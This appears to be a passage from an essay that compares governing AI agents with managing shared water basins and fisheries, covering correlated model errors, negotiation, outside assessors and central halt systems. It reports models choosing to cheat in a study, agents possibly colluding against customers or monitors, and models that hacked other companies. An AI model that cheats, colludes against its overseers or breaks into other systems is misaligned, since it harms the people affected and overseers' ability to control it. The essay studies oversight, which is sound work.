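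Agents from different companies may still rely on the same few base models, so a flaw in one model could affect many agents at once, just as a drought on the Colorado would affect every basin that buys its water. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues therefore distinguish the number of centres from the diversity of their behaviour. They gave the same cases to Luna and Sol, two models from one company, which agreed on whether to start cheating 66 per cent of the time. If the models had cheated at the same rates but chosen independently, they would have agreed 53 per cent of the time. This suggests that models from one company can differ considerably, but it does not show how often copies of the same model err together.

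Operators could use models from several developers, but the models might still make the same errors if their developers trained them on similar data. Testers could check for this by giving the models identical problems and counting the errors they share.

But more diversity might make cooperation harder. Piatti and colleagues found that agents sustained resources longer when prompted to consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did. For copies of one model, answering that question is close to predicting what the others will do. Copies may therefore agree on restraint more easily, but they may also all make the same mistake at once.

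### Time to learn

West Basin's users took ten years to agree on their first cut in pumping, and the basin survived because seawater moved into it slowly. AI agents can act much faster than a committee can meet. For example, a fault that doubles every ten minutes grows 4,096-fold in two hours.

Agents can also test rules quickly, as Rehm's agents did by trying each law on a copy of the lake. Such trials suit problems like a congested service, which recovers once traffic falls, but they are a poor way to learn about break-ins, because nobody can recall stolen data. Trials can also miss delayed effects, as Rehm's previews did by leaving out removals that would happen only in later rounds. Designers could slow agents down, limit what each can do and try new rules on a small group first, but these precautions would reduce the speed that makes agents useful.

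### Cheap negotiation and complete records

Software agents could conduct many of the negotiations between water authorities at little cost, keep a full record and recalculate the terms whenever the river changed. This could help human authorities even if agents never governed themselves. Agents can also write an agreement as a program that applies the same limit to everyone, though the program would also apply a badly drafted limit.

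Lower negotiating costs would not settle disputes over who should lose. In California's groundwater basins, such disputes seem to have been a bigger obstacle than legal fees. Rehm's agents had no legal fees, yet across the three lakes they passed only 1.6 per cent of the proposed laws whose previews named a member for removal. Lower negotiating costs also make it easier for agents to collude against customers or monitors.

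### Several human bodies and one emergency stop

Human organizations already have lasting identities, budgets and legal duties, so having them govern agents avoids several of these problems. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring. The programme has protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Whether it creates new centres of authority depends on what the assessors can decide without OpenAI's permission. If they can only advise, they resemble the Nova Scotia fishers' committees, which could not bind the minister.

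The case for central safety control is strongest for fast or irreversible harms, where waiting for agreement could be disastrous. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, also from November 2026, lists a central halt system among the company's controls. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system covers model workloads across the company's research infrastructure and stops their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system itself goes down, so a failure at the centre does not leave the models running unsupervised.

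A halt system still depends on someone being willing to use it, as Brazil's forest protection depended on its president. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in 2026, but only after its models had hacked other companies. Letting each of several bodies stop a system without the others' consent would reduce this dependence, but it would also cause more false alarms. If three bodies each independently call a needless halt in 5 per cent of years, there is a 14 per cent chance of at least one needless halt in any year.

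OpenAI's system also can't stop another company's models. Amodei (2026), who runs OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that where many actors can build powerful AI, safety depends on how each developer tests its models and whether it is willing, or required, to hold one back. He also proposes principles for legislation. Some US lawmakers want to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, which could provide a state backstop. California's groundwater backstop shows the risk of relying on legal power alone in an emergency, since a single lawsuit delayed its first use for more than a year.
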